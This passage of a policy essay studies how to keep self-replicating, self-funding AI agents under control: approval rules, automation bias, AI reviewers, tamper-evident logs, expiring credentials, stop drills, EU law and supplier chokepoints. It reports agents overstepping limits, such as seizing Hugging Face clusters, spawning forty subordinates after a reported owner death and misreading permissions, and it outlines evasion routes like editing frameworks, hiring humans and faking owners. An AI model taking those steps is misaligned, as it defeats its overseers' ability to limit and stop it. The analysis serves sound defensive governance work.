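Instructions alone will not enforce any of this, because an agent that can edit its framework can delete the pause. Shavit and colleagues also point out that an agent could get around a ban by persuading someone else to do the forbidden thing, for example by email. It could also pay someone through a platform such as RentAHuman. It is safer to withhold the access an agent would need. Ines can keep the hosting password herself and have a separate program, on a machine the agents cannot reach, rent a server once she has agreed.

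Approval rules would still not cover agents that take over machines instead of renting them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need approval from anyone at OpenAI, because they never went through a channel where someone could refuse. An approval rule works only if agents are confined to a closed environment, and Shavit and colleagues doubted that existing environments could hold highly capable agents.

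*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person involved. Osogami thinks developers can screen out single harmful actions, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe. In the simplest version of his proposal, an agent may take $T$ steps alone only if people already know that runs of up to $T-1$ steps carry very low risk. Under a limit of 1,000 steps, Ines would have to return five times a day. The limit would also have to count a copy's steps together with its parent's, or an agent could avoid it by starting a new copy at step 999.

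His warning is sound for harm in general, since a fraud can consist entirely of emails that each look innocent. It matters less here because an agent cannot become a self-sustaining population without copies, machines and money, however many harmless steps it takes.

### Do people read what they approve?

Ten minutes a day is enough only if Ines thinks about the requests, and research on older systems gives reason to doubt that she would. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He concluded that people are unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems without fixing them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Green wanted agencies to show evidence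 that a form of oversight works before they adopt it.

The algorithms Green had in mind mostly advise officials. The best data on agents that wait for permission come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% by August 2026. These rates prove little by themselves, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

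Anthropic tested whether people would refuse to approve a harmful command. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

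Many users had also stopped the requests from appearing. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that, in effect, let it run any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own software. The testers were also working on a practice project with nothing of their own at stake, and someone guarding a company's database might read more carefully. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

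A person with 20 requests a day would be more like a tester at the start of a session, but even those testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. More hopefully, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, which outlined what it was about to do. A request to start ten copies with a new hosting company is more like a plan than like another command late in a long session. But people may reject plans because they dislike the design, and nobody has published a test of how carefully people judge requests to make copies.

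Even a careful person has trouble with an agent that keeps trying. Suppose Ines refuses a bad request nine times in ten. If the agent can make the request 20 times, the chance that she approves it at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If the agent has to stop after three refusals in a row, the chance falls to 27%. Human approval therefore needs a rule that stops the agent after repeated refusals. Anthropic's replacement for manual approval has such a rule. It hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the session if no user is there.

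### Should software do the approving?

That replacement, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is a second AI model that reviews an action before it happens. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. So for routine commands, a person clicking through requests adds almost no protection beyond what the software provides.

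Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work in each.

The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, and an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. One user had told Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

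The same mistake would be serious if it let agents copy themselves. If Ines tells her agents to get ready for a busy weekend, a lenient reviewer might count that as approval for twenty new servers. Whoever gives approval should therefore specify the action, the number and the cost.

Shavit and colleagues raise two further problems with AI reviewers. Hostile text that hijacks an agent may also hijack its reviewer, and a reviewer that uses the same model as the agent can double the cost of inference. Anthropic's design reduces the first problem by not showing the reviewer the text an agent reads, and the second by running a quick check before a slower one. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Software could sensibly review the 5,000 ordinary actions and leave the 20 to Ines.

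### What auditable control requires

Human approval covers only a few of an agent's actions. For the rest, the owner has to be able to find out what the agent did, and to limit or stop it. Guaranteeing this requires a named owner, a fixed scope of authority, logs the agent cannot alter, permissions that expire and a tested way to stop the agent.

Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, and they would not accept an AI system alone as that entity. The named owner also needs the passwords and the ability to stop the agent, and someone must take over if the owner dies or leaves. When the South Korean developer told an agent that its owner was dead, the agent opened a wallet and started about forty subordinates. Under auditable control, the owner's death would end the agent's authority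 to do either.

An agent's scope has to be in writing because a short instruction can leave too much open. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use other sites, hand work to other agents, or act without reporting back. A written scope would answer these questions and set a budget, and a copy would get a share of its parent's budget instead of a new one. A reviewer could also check the agent's actions against it. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer noticed the mismatch.

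Logs are useful only if the agent cannot rewrite them. One standard method is to store with each entry $e_n$ a short fingerprint $h_n$, which a function $H$ computes from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, e_n)$$

If an agent changes Monday's entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. An agent that controls the whole machine could recompute them all, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. The method reveals changed entries but not actions that were never logged. To find those, Ines would need records from where they took effect, such as the hosting company's bill and the wallet's public transactions.

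Expiring permissions do the most to prevent a population from outliving its owner. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. If Ines's agents have passwords that last seven days and she walks away, they all lose access within a week, even if defenders haven't found them. Ines might renew the passwords without looking at the logs, but her renewal would still show that the agents had an owner.

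A timer inside the framework doesn't help if the agent can edit the framework. The time limit has to be on something another party issues, such as a hosting account or a key for buying inference. A wallet's secret key never expires, so Ines should keep the main fund herself and give the agent a week's money at a time.

Shavit and colleagues argue that an agent should not be able to halt or tamper with its own shutdown, and that a user's order to stop an agent should also stop every agent it has started. They also want agents to prepare for interruption. For example, an agent stopped after sending two of five meeting invitations might leave behind a small program that tells those two people the meeting may not happen. Since an agent's owner may be unwilling or unable to act, they suggest that the company running the agent system, or whoever owns the machines, should be able to stop it too.

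Only a drill can show whether the stop order works. Ines could give the order once a month and then check every server for copies still running. If the order stops only nineteen of twenty copies, it has failed, because the last one could keep going on its own. A drill might have shortened OpenAI's ten-day search for running versions of its own models.

### How Automaton compares

Automaton's documentation promises its creator full audit rights, but this does not guarantee oversight because nothing obliges the creator to use them. Conway Research can describe the agent with the phrase "No human operator required" without contradicting that promise. COAI Research makes this point and adds that, as agents have offspring, there are soon more descendants than one person can oversee.

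| Part of auditable control | Automaton |
| --- | --- |
| Named owner | A creator, whom the agent knows by a wallet address and who need not intervene |
| Fixed scope | Three broad laws, within which the agent chooses its own work |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | An audit log on the machine the agent operates |
| Permissions that expire | The agent keeps running as long as it has credit |
| Tested stop | The creator's commands show status and logs and add money |

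To fix this, COAI Research proposes that agents record every change to their code in a tamper-proof ledger outside their control, and that a public register list each copy and its parent. Agents could run freely until their money, number of copies or market influence passed a threshold, and people would then have to review them.

A threshold makes sense for money, since nobody needs to review an agent that has earned $40. But a threshold is risky for copies, so a person should approve the first one. If the threshold were ten, nine copies could exist before anyone had agreed to them, and in the earlier example with a takedown rate of 0.10 a day, a lineage that begins with nine copies dies out less than 1% of the time.

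### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

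Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people can supervise a system and stop it. It does not require a person to approve each action in advance. The closest it comes is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

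One of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles comes closer to auditable control. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the note calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 would have little effect on self-sustaining populations, mainly because it covers only high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists these uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and keeping critical infrastructure safe. Subtitling videos and writing code for freelance clients are not on the list. An agent is classed as high-risk because of the work it does, regardless of whether it copies itself or holds its own money. An agent that sorted job applications would fall under the rule, but the duties belong to the companies that provide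 and use the system, so if there were no such company, nobody would have to build the stop button.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further delay. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

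The article does mention automation bias, and it requires companies to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the system. Awareness is a weak remedy if people behave like Anthropic's testers, who were professionals and knew they were being evaluated. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could cite that word to ask for the kind of evidence Green wanted, such as how often a company's overseers catch a planted error.

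### Can people oversee millions of agents?

Xu rejects the whole approach. He argues that with millions of agents, manual oversight becomes "physically impossible", and that for small payments it costs far more than the payment is worth. He is right about small payments. If Ines values her time at $30 an hour, taking 30 seconds to approve a tenth-of-a-cent payment for inference costs her 25 cents, or 250 times the payment. A daily budget solves this problem because she approves the total instead of each payment.

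Human approval is more practical than the total number of agents suggests, because the agents have many different owners. If 100,000 people owned a million agents, each person would have ten on average. A company with 100,000 agents would find it harder. If each agent needed 20 approvals a day at 30 seconds apiece, the company would need about 2,100 full-time employees to give them. It could avoid this by approving in batches, for example up to 500 extra copies until Monday, which still limits both the number of copies and how long the approval lasts. If each agent really did need 20 such decisions a day, the agents would be opening accounts and renting machines at a rate that should worry the company.

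Kolt goes further, arguing that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts on another's behalf, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a serious problem for audit and supervision. OpenAI's agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters in less time than many companies leave between checks. The problem is less serious for approval and expiry, which do not depend on anyone keeping up with the agent. A fast agent still has to wait for approval, and its password expires on schedule even if nobody understood what it did.

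### If only the law-abiding comply

The main objection is that a person who wants to release a self-sustaining population will not ask for approval, keep honest logs or set an expiry date. They can run an open-weight model in a framework with all the checks removed, and if a lawsuit would not deter them, a rule on logs is unlikely to.

The objection is correct about such people, but agents can also lose their owners by accident. Most of those owners would follow a rule if their software did so by default, and a weekly expiry would stop their agents automatically. OpenAI was also trying to follow its own safety rules when it lost control of its agents.

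The rule would also make the remaining agents easier to recognise. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that links it to the person or company behind it. Before a high-stakes transaction, such as a large payment, the other party could demand the identifier and refuse to deal with an agent that had none. Number plates work in a similar way. A thief can still drive without them, but police can pick out the car because nearly every other car has them.

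How well this works depends on how many lawful agents carry an identifier. Suppose one in every 1,000 agents renting servers has no owner. Today a hosting company can't pick it out by its missing identifier, because the other 999 don't have one either. If 99% of the lawful agents carried one, about ten would lack it, and the company would have about 11 agents to look into instead of 1,000. If 99.9% did, it would have about two. A company that refused every agent without an identifier would inconvenience a few lawful owners, who could then register.

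Because law-abiding owners would comply, agents without an owner would stand out to suppliers that check. People who release agents on purpose would respond by faking owners, using stolen identities, shell companies or hired strangers. Shavit and colleagues expect strong incentives to cheat, as there are with identity checks in banking. But faking an owner takes money and effort and leaves a trail, and an agent might have to do it again for each new host.

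Identifiers can also reduce privacy, since a government could use a record of who runs which agent to watch its citizens. Shavit and colleagues would therefore keep them optional in many situations and let people run agents anonymously when little is at stake. It makes more sense to require an owner for renting a server with a powerful processor than for running a bot that renames files, which endangers no one even if it is forgotten.

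Some agents would never deal with anyone who could ask for an identifier. For example, a worm that runs its own model on hijacked television boxes buys nothing and opens no accounts, and the owners of the boxes have no chance to refuse it.

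## Which services could refuse to supply them?

An agent that pays its own way has to buy things, and each seller is a possible control point, a service whose operator could refuse the agent or report it. The agent needs a model, computing power to run it on, money, accounts with other companies and, to spread, more machines. Some sellers already check who their customers are, but hardly any look for AI agents that have no owner.

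### Models

A company that sells inference has the most direct control, because it sees every request and can close the account. Nolan points out that the largest models also have to run in data centres, which makes them easier to monitor and shut down. Governments can use this control too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A similar order about ownerless agents would be harder to obey, because Anthropic would first have to identify them among its customers.

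Anthropic has a partial way of doing this. In April it began asking some Claude users for a government identity document and a live selfie, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026). ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.) In July it changed its privacy policy so that it could ask for the same documents when a user appeals after their account is flagged. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as limiting this to a small subset of users. An ownerless agent whose account was flagged would have no face to photograph for the selfie, but one that bought modest amounts of inference and did ordinary work might never be flagged.

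The Free Press Journal also reports that users objected to the checks and that some said they would move to competitors, which did not ask for identification. If only one company checks, it loses customers to the others, so a legal duty on all of them would work better than voluntary checks. The duty would also have to cover resellers, because when an agent buys Claude through OpenRouter with cryptocurrency, Anthropic's direct customer is OpenRouter.

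No such duty can cover an open-weight model that an agent runs for itself. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Roye Bass, an analyst at the security firm Halcyon, who says that attackers can now download GLM-5.2 and run it locally to produce phishing emails and fraud scripts. Before, they had to buy malicious models or stolen access keys from other criminals. The founder of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, has said the company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. If it does, an agent that Anthropic cut off would lose little by switching to it.

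A government could restrict future releases, but it could not recall models that people have already downloaded. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a US rule issued in November instead removed the export control on the weights of advanced models. The change matters little here, because the control had always exempted published weights and officials had already said they would not enforce the wider rule it belonged to.

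In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that banning open models would not prevent self-sovereign agents, and that people might want more open models to defend themselves. He is right that a ban would come too late for today's models, but it could still slow improvement in the models that agents can use without any company being able to cut them off. Large companies have less need of open models for defence, because they can already rent stronger models than any open one. The self-defence argument is better for defenders who cannot send confidential data to a model company, or whose requests its safety filters would block.

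An agent running on GLM-5.2 would be difficult to stop with text meant to hijack it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, never managed to hijack the model with publicly available attacks. It resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones.

An agent that uses an open model still needs hardware to run it. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, and an H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an agent would need at least 13 of them to hold the uncompressed model. At $320 a week each, they would cost about $4,200 a week. An agent that could not afford this would buy inference on GLM-5.2 from a host that runs it for many customers, and that host can refuse an agent just as Anthropic can. Only models small enough to run on an agent's own machines, such as the 27-billion-weight Qwen model that copied itself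 in Palisade's tests, have no provider that could refuse the agent.

### Computing power

Cloud companies in the United States generally know little about their customers. When the Commerce Department asked what they collect before opening an account, they said practices vary but they normally require an email address and a means of payment, both of which an agent can get.

The department proposed to change this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The Bureau, which runs US export controls, was worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack someone and quickly move to new servers. Some of them rent through foreign resellers that may not record who they are. Under the proposal, American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the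 same. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The government could restrict accounts from particular countries or people. A company with a good anti-abuse programme could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

The proposal has not advanced since its consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* still gave its status as "processing consultation". AGORA, another database of AI laws, also lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

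Even if the proposal became law, it would be poorly suited to ownerless agents, because it covers only foreign customers. An agent has no nationality and could claim to be an American business. Most of those who commented on an early outline favoured checking every new customer, which would close that gap. Some of them doubted that checks would work, because skilled criminals know how to get round them. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but also expected the proposed solutions to be ineffective. Another worry was that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States.

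These are strong objections if the aim is to stop a determined spy agency. An agent that has to re-establish a false identity at every host is in a weaker position, especially if it earns only a few dollars a day above its costs. A stolen or borrowed identity that costs a criminal gang almost nothing could use up a week of such an agent's savings.

*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly against identity checks in AI, though it accepts them in narrow cases such as early access to the most advanced systems. It says that wider rules would chill speech and expose private information, that officials would struggle to tell risky security work from routine work, and that governments should first try heavier penalties and better enforcement. A cloud company wouldn't need to judge the work if it checked only who was renting a powerful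 processor, and not what they were doing with it. Heavier penalties do little about an agent with nobody behind it to punish. The loss of privacy remains a problem, and it grows with the number of people a rule covers.

A different US rule, in force since November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the rule begins to apply at roughly 760 H100s. Renting that many would cost more than $240,000 a week, far more than any known agent has earned.

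One part of the rule would be useful against ownerless agents, because it requires chip suppliers to ask foreign data centres about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register similarly makes some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer checking its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. A government could adapt these rules so that data centres must be able to name a person or company behind each customer. At present they only need to find out whether the customer is one of the restricted companies.

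Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated purchases instead. A population would probably leave such a pattern. For example, a new account might rent a processor through the host's automated interface, install the same software as an earlier account and pay from a wallet that the earlier account had funded. Ordinary businesses also rent servers automatically, so a monitoring program would flag many of them by mistake. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, 100 of which are ownerless agents, and its program flags 90% of the agents and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 agents and 999 ordinary customers. Only about one flagged account in twelve would be an agent, but the host would have to ask only about 1,100 customers for identification, rather than all 100,000. That would also partly answer Cato's objection about privacy.

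Agents could learn to look like ordinary customers by renting servers slowly and from many hosts. But renting slowly would slow their copying, making them easier for defenders to outpace.

Checks at cloud companies don't cover computers that people already own. In 2025 a model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, copied itself in the Fudan team's tests. A hobbyist could run such a model at home without any company's permission, and a worm that infected the hobbyist's computer could run one there too.

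### Money

The wallet is the hardest thing to take away from an agent. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the protocol, the shared rules that every computer on the network follows. But a company may control the coins inside the wallet. Automaton makes all its purchases in stablecoins, and the largest stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze their coins at any address. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to do this when a court or an agency lawfully orders it.

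Freezing stablecoins works only if someone has identified the agent's address and the issuer acts before the money moves. An agent can open a new wallet in seconds and spread its savings across several. It could also exchange its stablecoins for Bitcoin, which the servers in the Delft experiment used and which has no issuer that could freeze it. But a 20% fall in Bitcoin's price could then wipe out the reserve meant to pay for the agent's next few weeks.

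Most blockchains make every payment public, which gives defenders an advantage. The snipers that ruined Spore.fun's early launches found each new agent by watching the wallets that funded its creation, and investigators could do the same. If a host caught one copy and published its wallet address, other hosts could refuse money from that address and from any wallet it had funded. Agents can hide these links by using services that mix many people's coins, but the services charge a fee, and some exchanges refuse coins that have passed through them.

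Most large economies require exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, to identify their customers. An agent that both earns and spends stablecoins doesn't need an exchange, but the hosting company it pays probably does, because that company has to pay its staff and electricity bill in dollars or euros. A regulator could therefore require exchanges to refuse hosts that don't check their own customers. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI agents, and a host could avoid the requirement by using an exchange in a country with looser rules.

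Copying the reporting rules for banks would be less useful. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, a rule the Cato Institute uses to explain how identity checks are meant to work. An agent that spends $24 a day on a processor would take well over a year to spend $10,000.

Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay through its AI shopping programme, and Google's payment protocol requires a mandate signed by a person. Other companies sell similar checks. Biometric Update's *Sumsub, Teleport each release tools for managing AI agents at scale* describes a tool from Sumsub, an identity-checking firm, that ties each agent to a verified person and asks for that person when an automated payment looks risky. Sumsub's head of fraud prevention told the site that "automation itself isn't the problem – anonymity is". These checks keep ownerless agents away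 from most ordinary shoppers and shops, which limits what the agents can earn, but the checks don't stop a customer from paying directly into an agent's wallet.

### Accounts

Agents need accounts to find customers, advertise and use other companies' software. Websites usually cannot identify who is behind an agent. Ball, like Shavit and colleagues, wants agents to carry lasting identifiers, much as Americans keep one Social Security number for life.

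Such an identifier could work like this. Ines proves who she is to a registry, which might be a company or a public body. Her agent generates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the registry. Whenever the agent contacts a website, it signs the request with its secret key. The website checks the signature against the registered key and checks that the identifier is still valid. If the agent defrauds someone, the website reports the identifier, and the registry can cancel it or, on a court's order, reveal Ines's name.

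Identifiers would matter most when an agent copies itself. If a subtitler copies itself along with its secret key, websites will see the same identifier in use on twenty servers at once, and the registry can cancel it for all of them. Ines has to register any copy that is to have its own identifier. The agents cannot register themselves unless they find someone else to act as their owner.

The standards for identifying agents are at an early stage. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes work by Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Thousands of people may use the same company's agent, so a website that blocks the agent because of one abusive user also blocks all the others. Cloudflare's answer is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one user's account without giving the user's name,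 so that the website can block that account alone. A new coalition is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The coalition has not named its members, so it's hard to judge how many agent companies would follow any resulting standard.

A hashed user ID has to come from a company that runs the agent and vouches for its users. An ownerless agent running its own framework would have nobody to issue one, so websites would have to decide whether to refuse its unsigned requests. Few will do that while most legitimate agents also lack identifiers.

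Websites may want to check whether a visitor is human. Qu and colleagues suggest using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights or type distorted letters, or requiring a person to take part in sensitive cases. CAPTCHAs now stop fewer agents because models have become good at solving them. A stronger method is a credential that a person gets once, for example by showing a passport, and can then use to prove to any website that they are a real person. Cryptographers know how to design such credentials so that the website does not learn the person's name, the issuer does not learn which websites the person visits, and each person can open only a fixed number of accounts on each site.

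This would meet one of Ball's conditions, that people remain free to speak anonymously. He notes that a system could confirm that a human created a social media account without identifying that person. But he thinks nobody should be able to anonymously order synthetic genetic material or open an account with large-scale computing resources at Amazon's cloud service.

People could still sell or lend their credentials. Agents can already hire people, and someone short of money might verify an account for $20 without asking who wanted it. But if each person can verify only one account per website, an agent that wanted 1,000 accounts on one site would have to find 1,000 people and pay them $20,000 in total, and any of them might report it.

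Ball admits that nobody is close to building the identity system he describes. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and thinks a company or charity that does not yet exist may have to build it. A reader of his essay warned that knowing who is accountable for a decision can make people more comfortable with it than they should be.

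### Machines to spread to

As Clark explains in *Import AI 467*, the Toronto researchers' worm ran inference on its victims' processors, so there was no customer for anyone to check. Only the people who make, sell or maintain the machines can deny such a worm computing power.

Household devices are the weakest point. After its tests in October, Anthropic urged better security for them and warned that a population running on them could not be switched off from any central point, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The company expected such a population to spread slowly by the standards of worms, though Nolan reports its estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. Buildings have the same problem. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, security specialist Gallagher says that the owners of networked cameras, door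 controls and heating systems often do not know what devices they have and seldom update them.

The law could require device makers to fix the simplest security faults. Since April 2024, British law has barred companies from selling most connected consumer devices with a default password that many units share, and has required them to state how long they will provide security updates. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to sell devices without known exploitable weaknesses and to provide security updates after the sale. A password would have made a real difference in Anthropic's test, because the agents could get into the imitation devices without any login.

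Automatic updates may matter even more than passwords in stopping a population that runs on household devices. Most people would never notice that their smart oven was running a language model, so the takedown rate would be close to zero if it depended on owners. A maker that can update every oven it has sold could remove the model from all of them within days and fix the fault that let it in. The agent may control the device that the update runs on, so the maker would have to protect the update software from tampering.

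The makers of cheap products such as off-brand television boxes often disappear or stop supporting them soon after the sale, which leaves nobody to look after the devices. Online marketplaces could refuse to sell devices without a responsible maker, which would be easier than pursuing each factory. Even then, if devices last eight years and people replace them at a steady pace, more than 60% of today's insecure devices would still be in people's homes three years after the last one is sold.

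### Fewer agents, or none?

The history of spam gives some support to the claim by Qu and colleagues that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several large spam networks. Spam worldwide fell by about two-thirds almost overnight, but it was back near its old level within about four months because the spammers had found other hosts.

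The spammers were people who wanted to continue, and they had money and contacts. A population with no sponsor has only what its copies earn, so higher costs could do more than make it smaller. Take the earlier example of a copy that has $29 a day to spare and needs $168 to launch another. At a takedown rate of 0.10 a day, 100 such copies become about 900 in a month. Now suppose that every host demands a $200 deposit from customers it cannot identify, or that the agent has to pay someone $200 to lend an identity. This is the kind of friction for automated customers that Qu and colleagues have in mind. A copy now costs $368 and takes 12.7 days to afford instead of 5.8:

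$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} = \frac{29}{168 + 200} \approx 0.079 \text{ a day}$$

That is below the takedown rate, so the 100 copies shrink to about 53 in a month and eventually die out, even though defenders are no better at finding them. But if one borrowed identity were enough for ten accounts, the extra cost would be only $20 a copy, and the population would grow to about 500. Limiting accounts per person therefore matters as much as the check itself.

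New agents would also keep appearing. If people around the world released one new copy a day into these conditions, about 47 copies would be running at any time on average, even though every family of copies was dying out. In this sense, Qu and colleagues are right that control would not eliminate such agents. But the 47 would depend on people continuing to release new copies, so they would no longer be a self-sustaining population.

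The calculation assumes that every host applies the check. If one host in ten doesn't, agents will go there. The other hosts and carriers can refuse to deal with that host, as they did with McColo, but it may be in a country whose government protects it. Qu and colleagues' claim is therefore strongest for agents that steal their computing power or find a friendly host, and weakest for those that must buy everything from ordinary companies. Benavides's blogging agent, the shopkeepers of Andon Labs and the agents in OpenLife all have to buy from ordinary companies, and none is known to have covered its costs for long, even without these extra expenses.

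| What an agent needs | Who could refuse | What the law could require | What exists now | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model | Model companies and resellers | Identify customers who buy inference automatically on a large scale | Anthropic checks some accounts | Small open-weight models that agents run themselves |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and data centres | Identify anyone who rents a powerful processor | Usually an email address and a payment method; US checks aimed at large Chinese customers | Hosts that do not ask, and home computers |
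| Money | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges and payment companies | Freeze an ownerless agent's funds; deal only with hosts that check customers | Issuers can freeze coins; exchanges identify customers | Bitcoin, and new wallets that need no identity |
| Accounts | Websites and platforms | Ask for an agent identifier or proof of a human user | Early standards and commercial products | People who lend or sell their identities |
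| Machines to spread to | Device makers, sellers and owners | Unique passwords and automatic updates | A British law since 2024; main EU duties from December 2027 | Old devices that nobody updates |

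## Should the law forbid them or admit them under rules?

No country appears to have a law against launching an AI agent that funds and copies itself. The closest rules are international declarations, which are not binding, and duties on the largest AI developers.

### What binds now

Scientists warned about self-replicating AI well before anyone had built it. Pan and colleagues trace the concern to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Two later statements address it, though neither creates a legal duty. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing agreed on a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union named replication without human approval as one way an AI system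 could pose severe risks.

The Beijing wording covers what a system can do. Open-weight models already had the forbidden ability by the end of 2024, when they copied themselves in the Fudan tests. A law with the same wording would forbid many models that people use every day, whereas a law against conduct, such as starting copies that nobody approved, would still allow them.

The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replication only in an explanatory note, as one of the risks that large models might pose. Model companies can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists the ability to self-replicate among the things to consider. These duties apply only to the model's supplier, so someone who downloads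 an open-weight model and launches an agent with it has no duties under the code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as such a risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An AI population that stole $10,000 a day would take 274 years to reach $1 billion. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

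### Did the AI companies loosen their own rules?

Company policies used to be more specific than the law. In early 2025, Pan and colleagues could still cite an OpenAI framework that rated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, its highest level. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came closer to describing a self-sustaining population. One of its warning levels was for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

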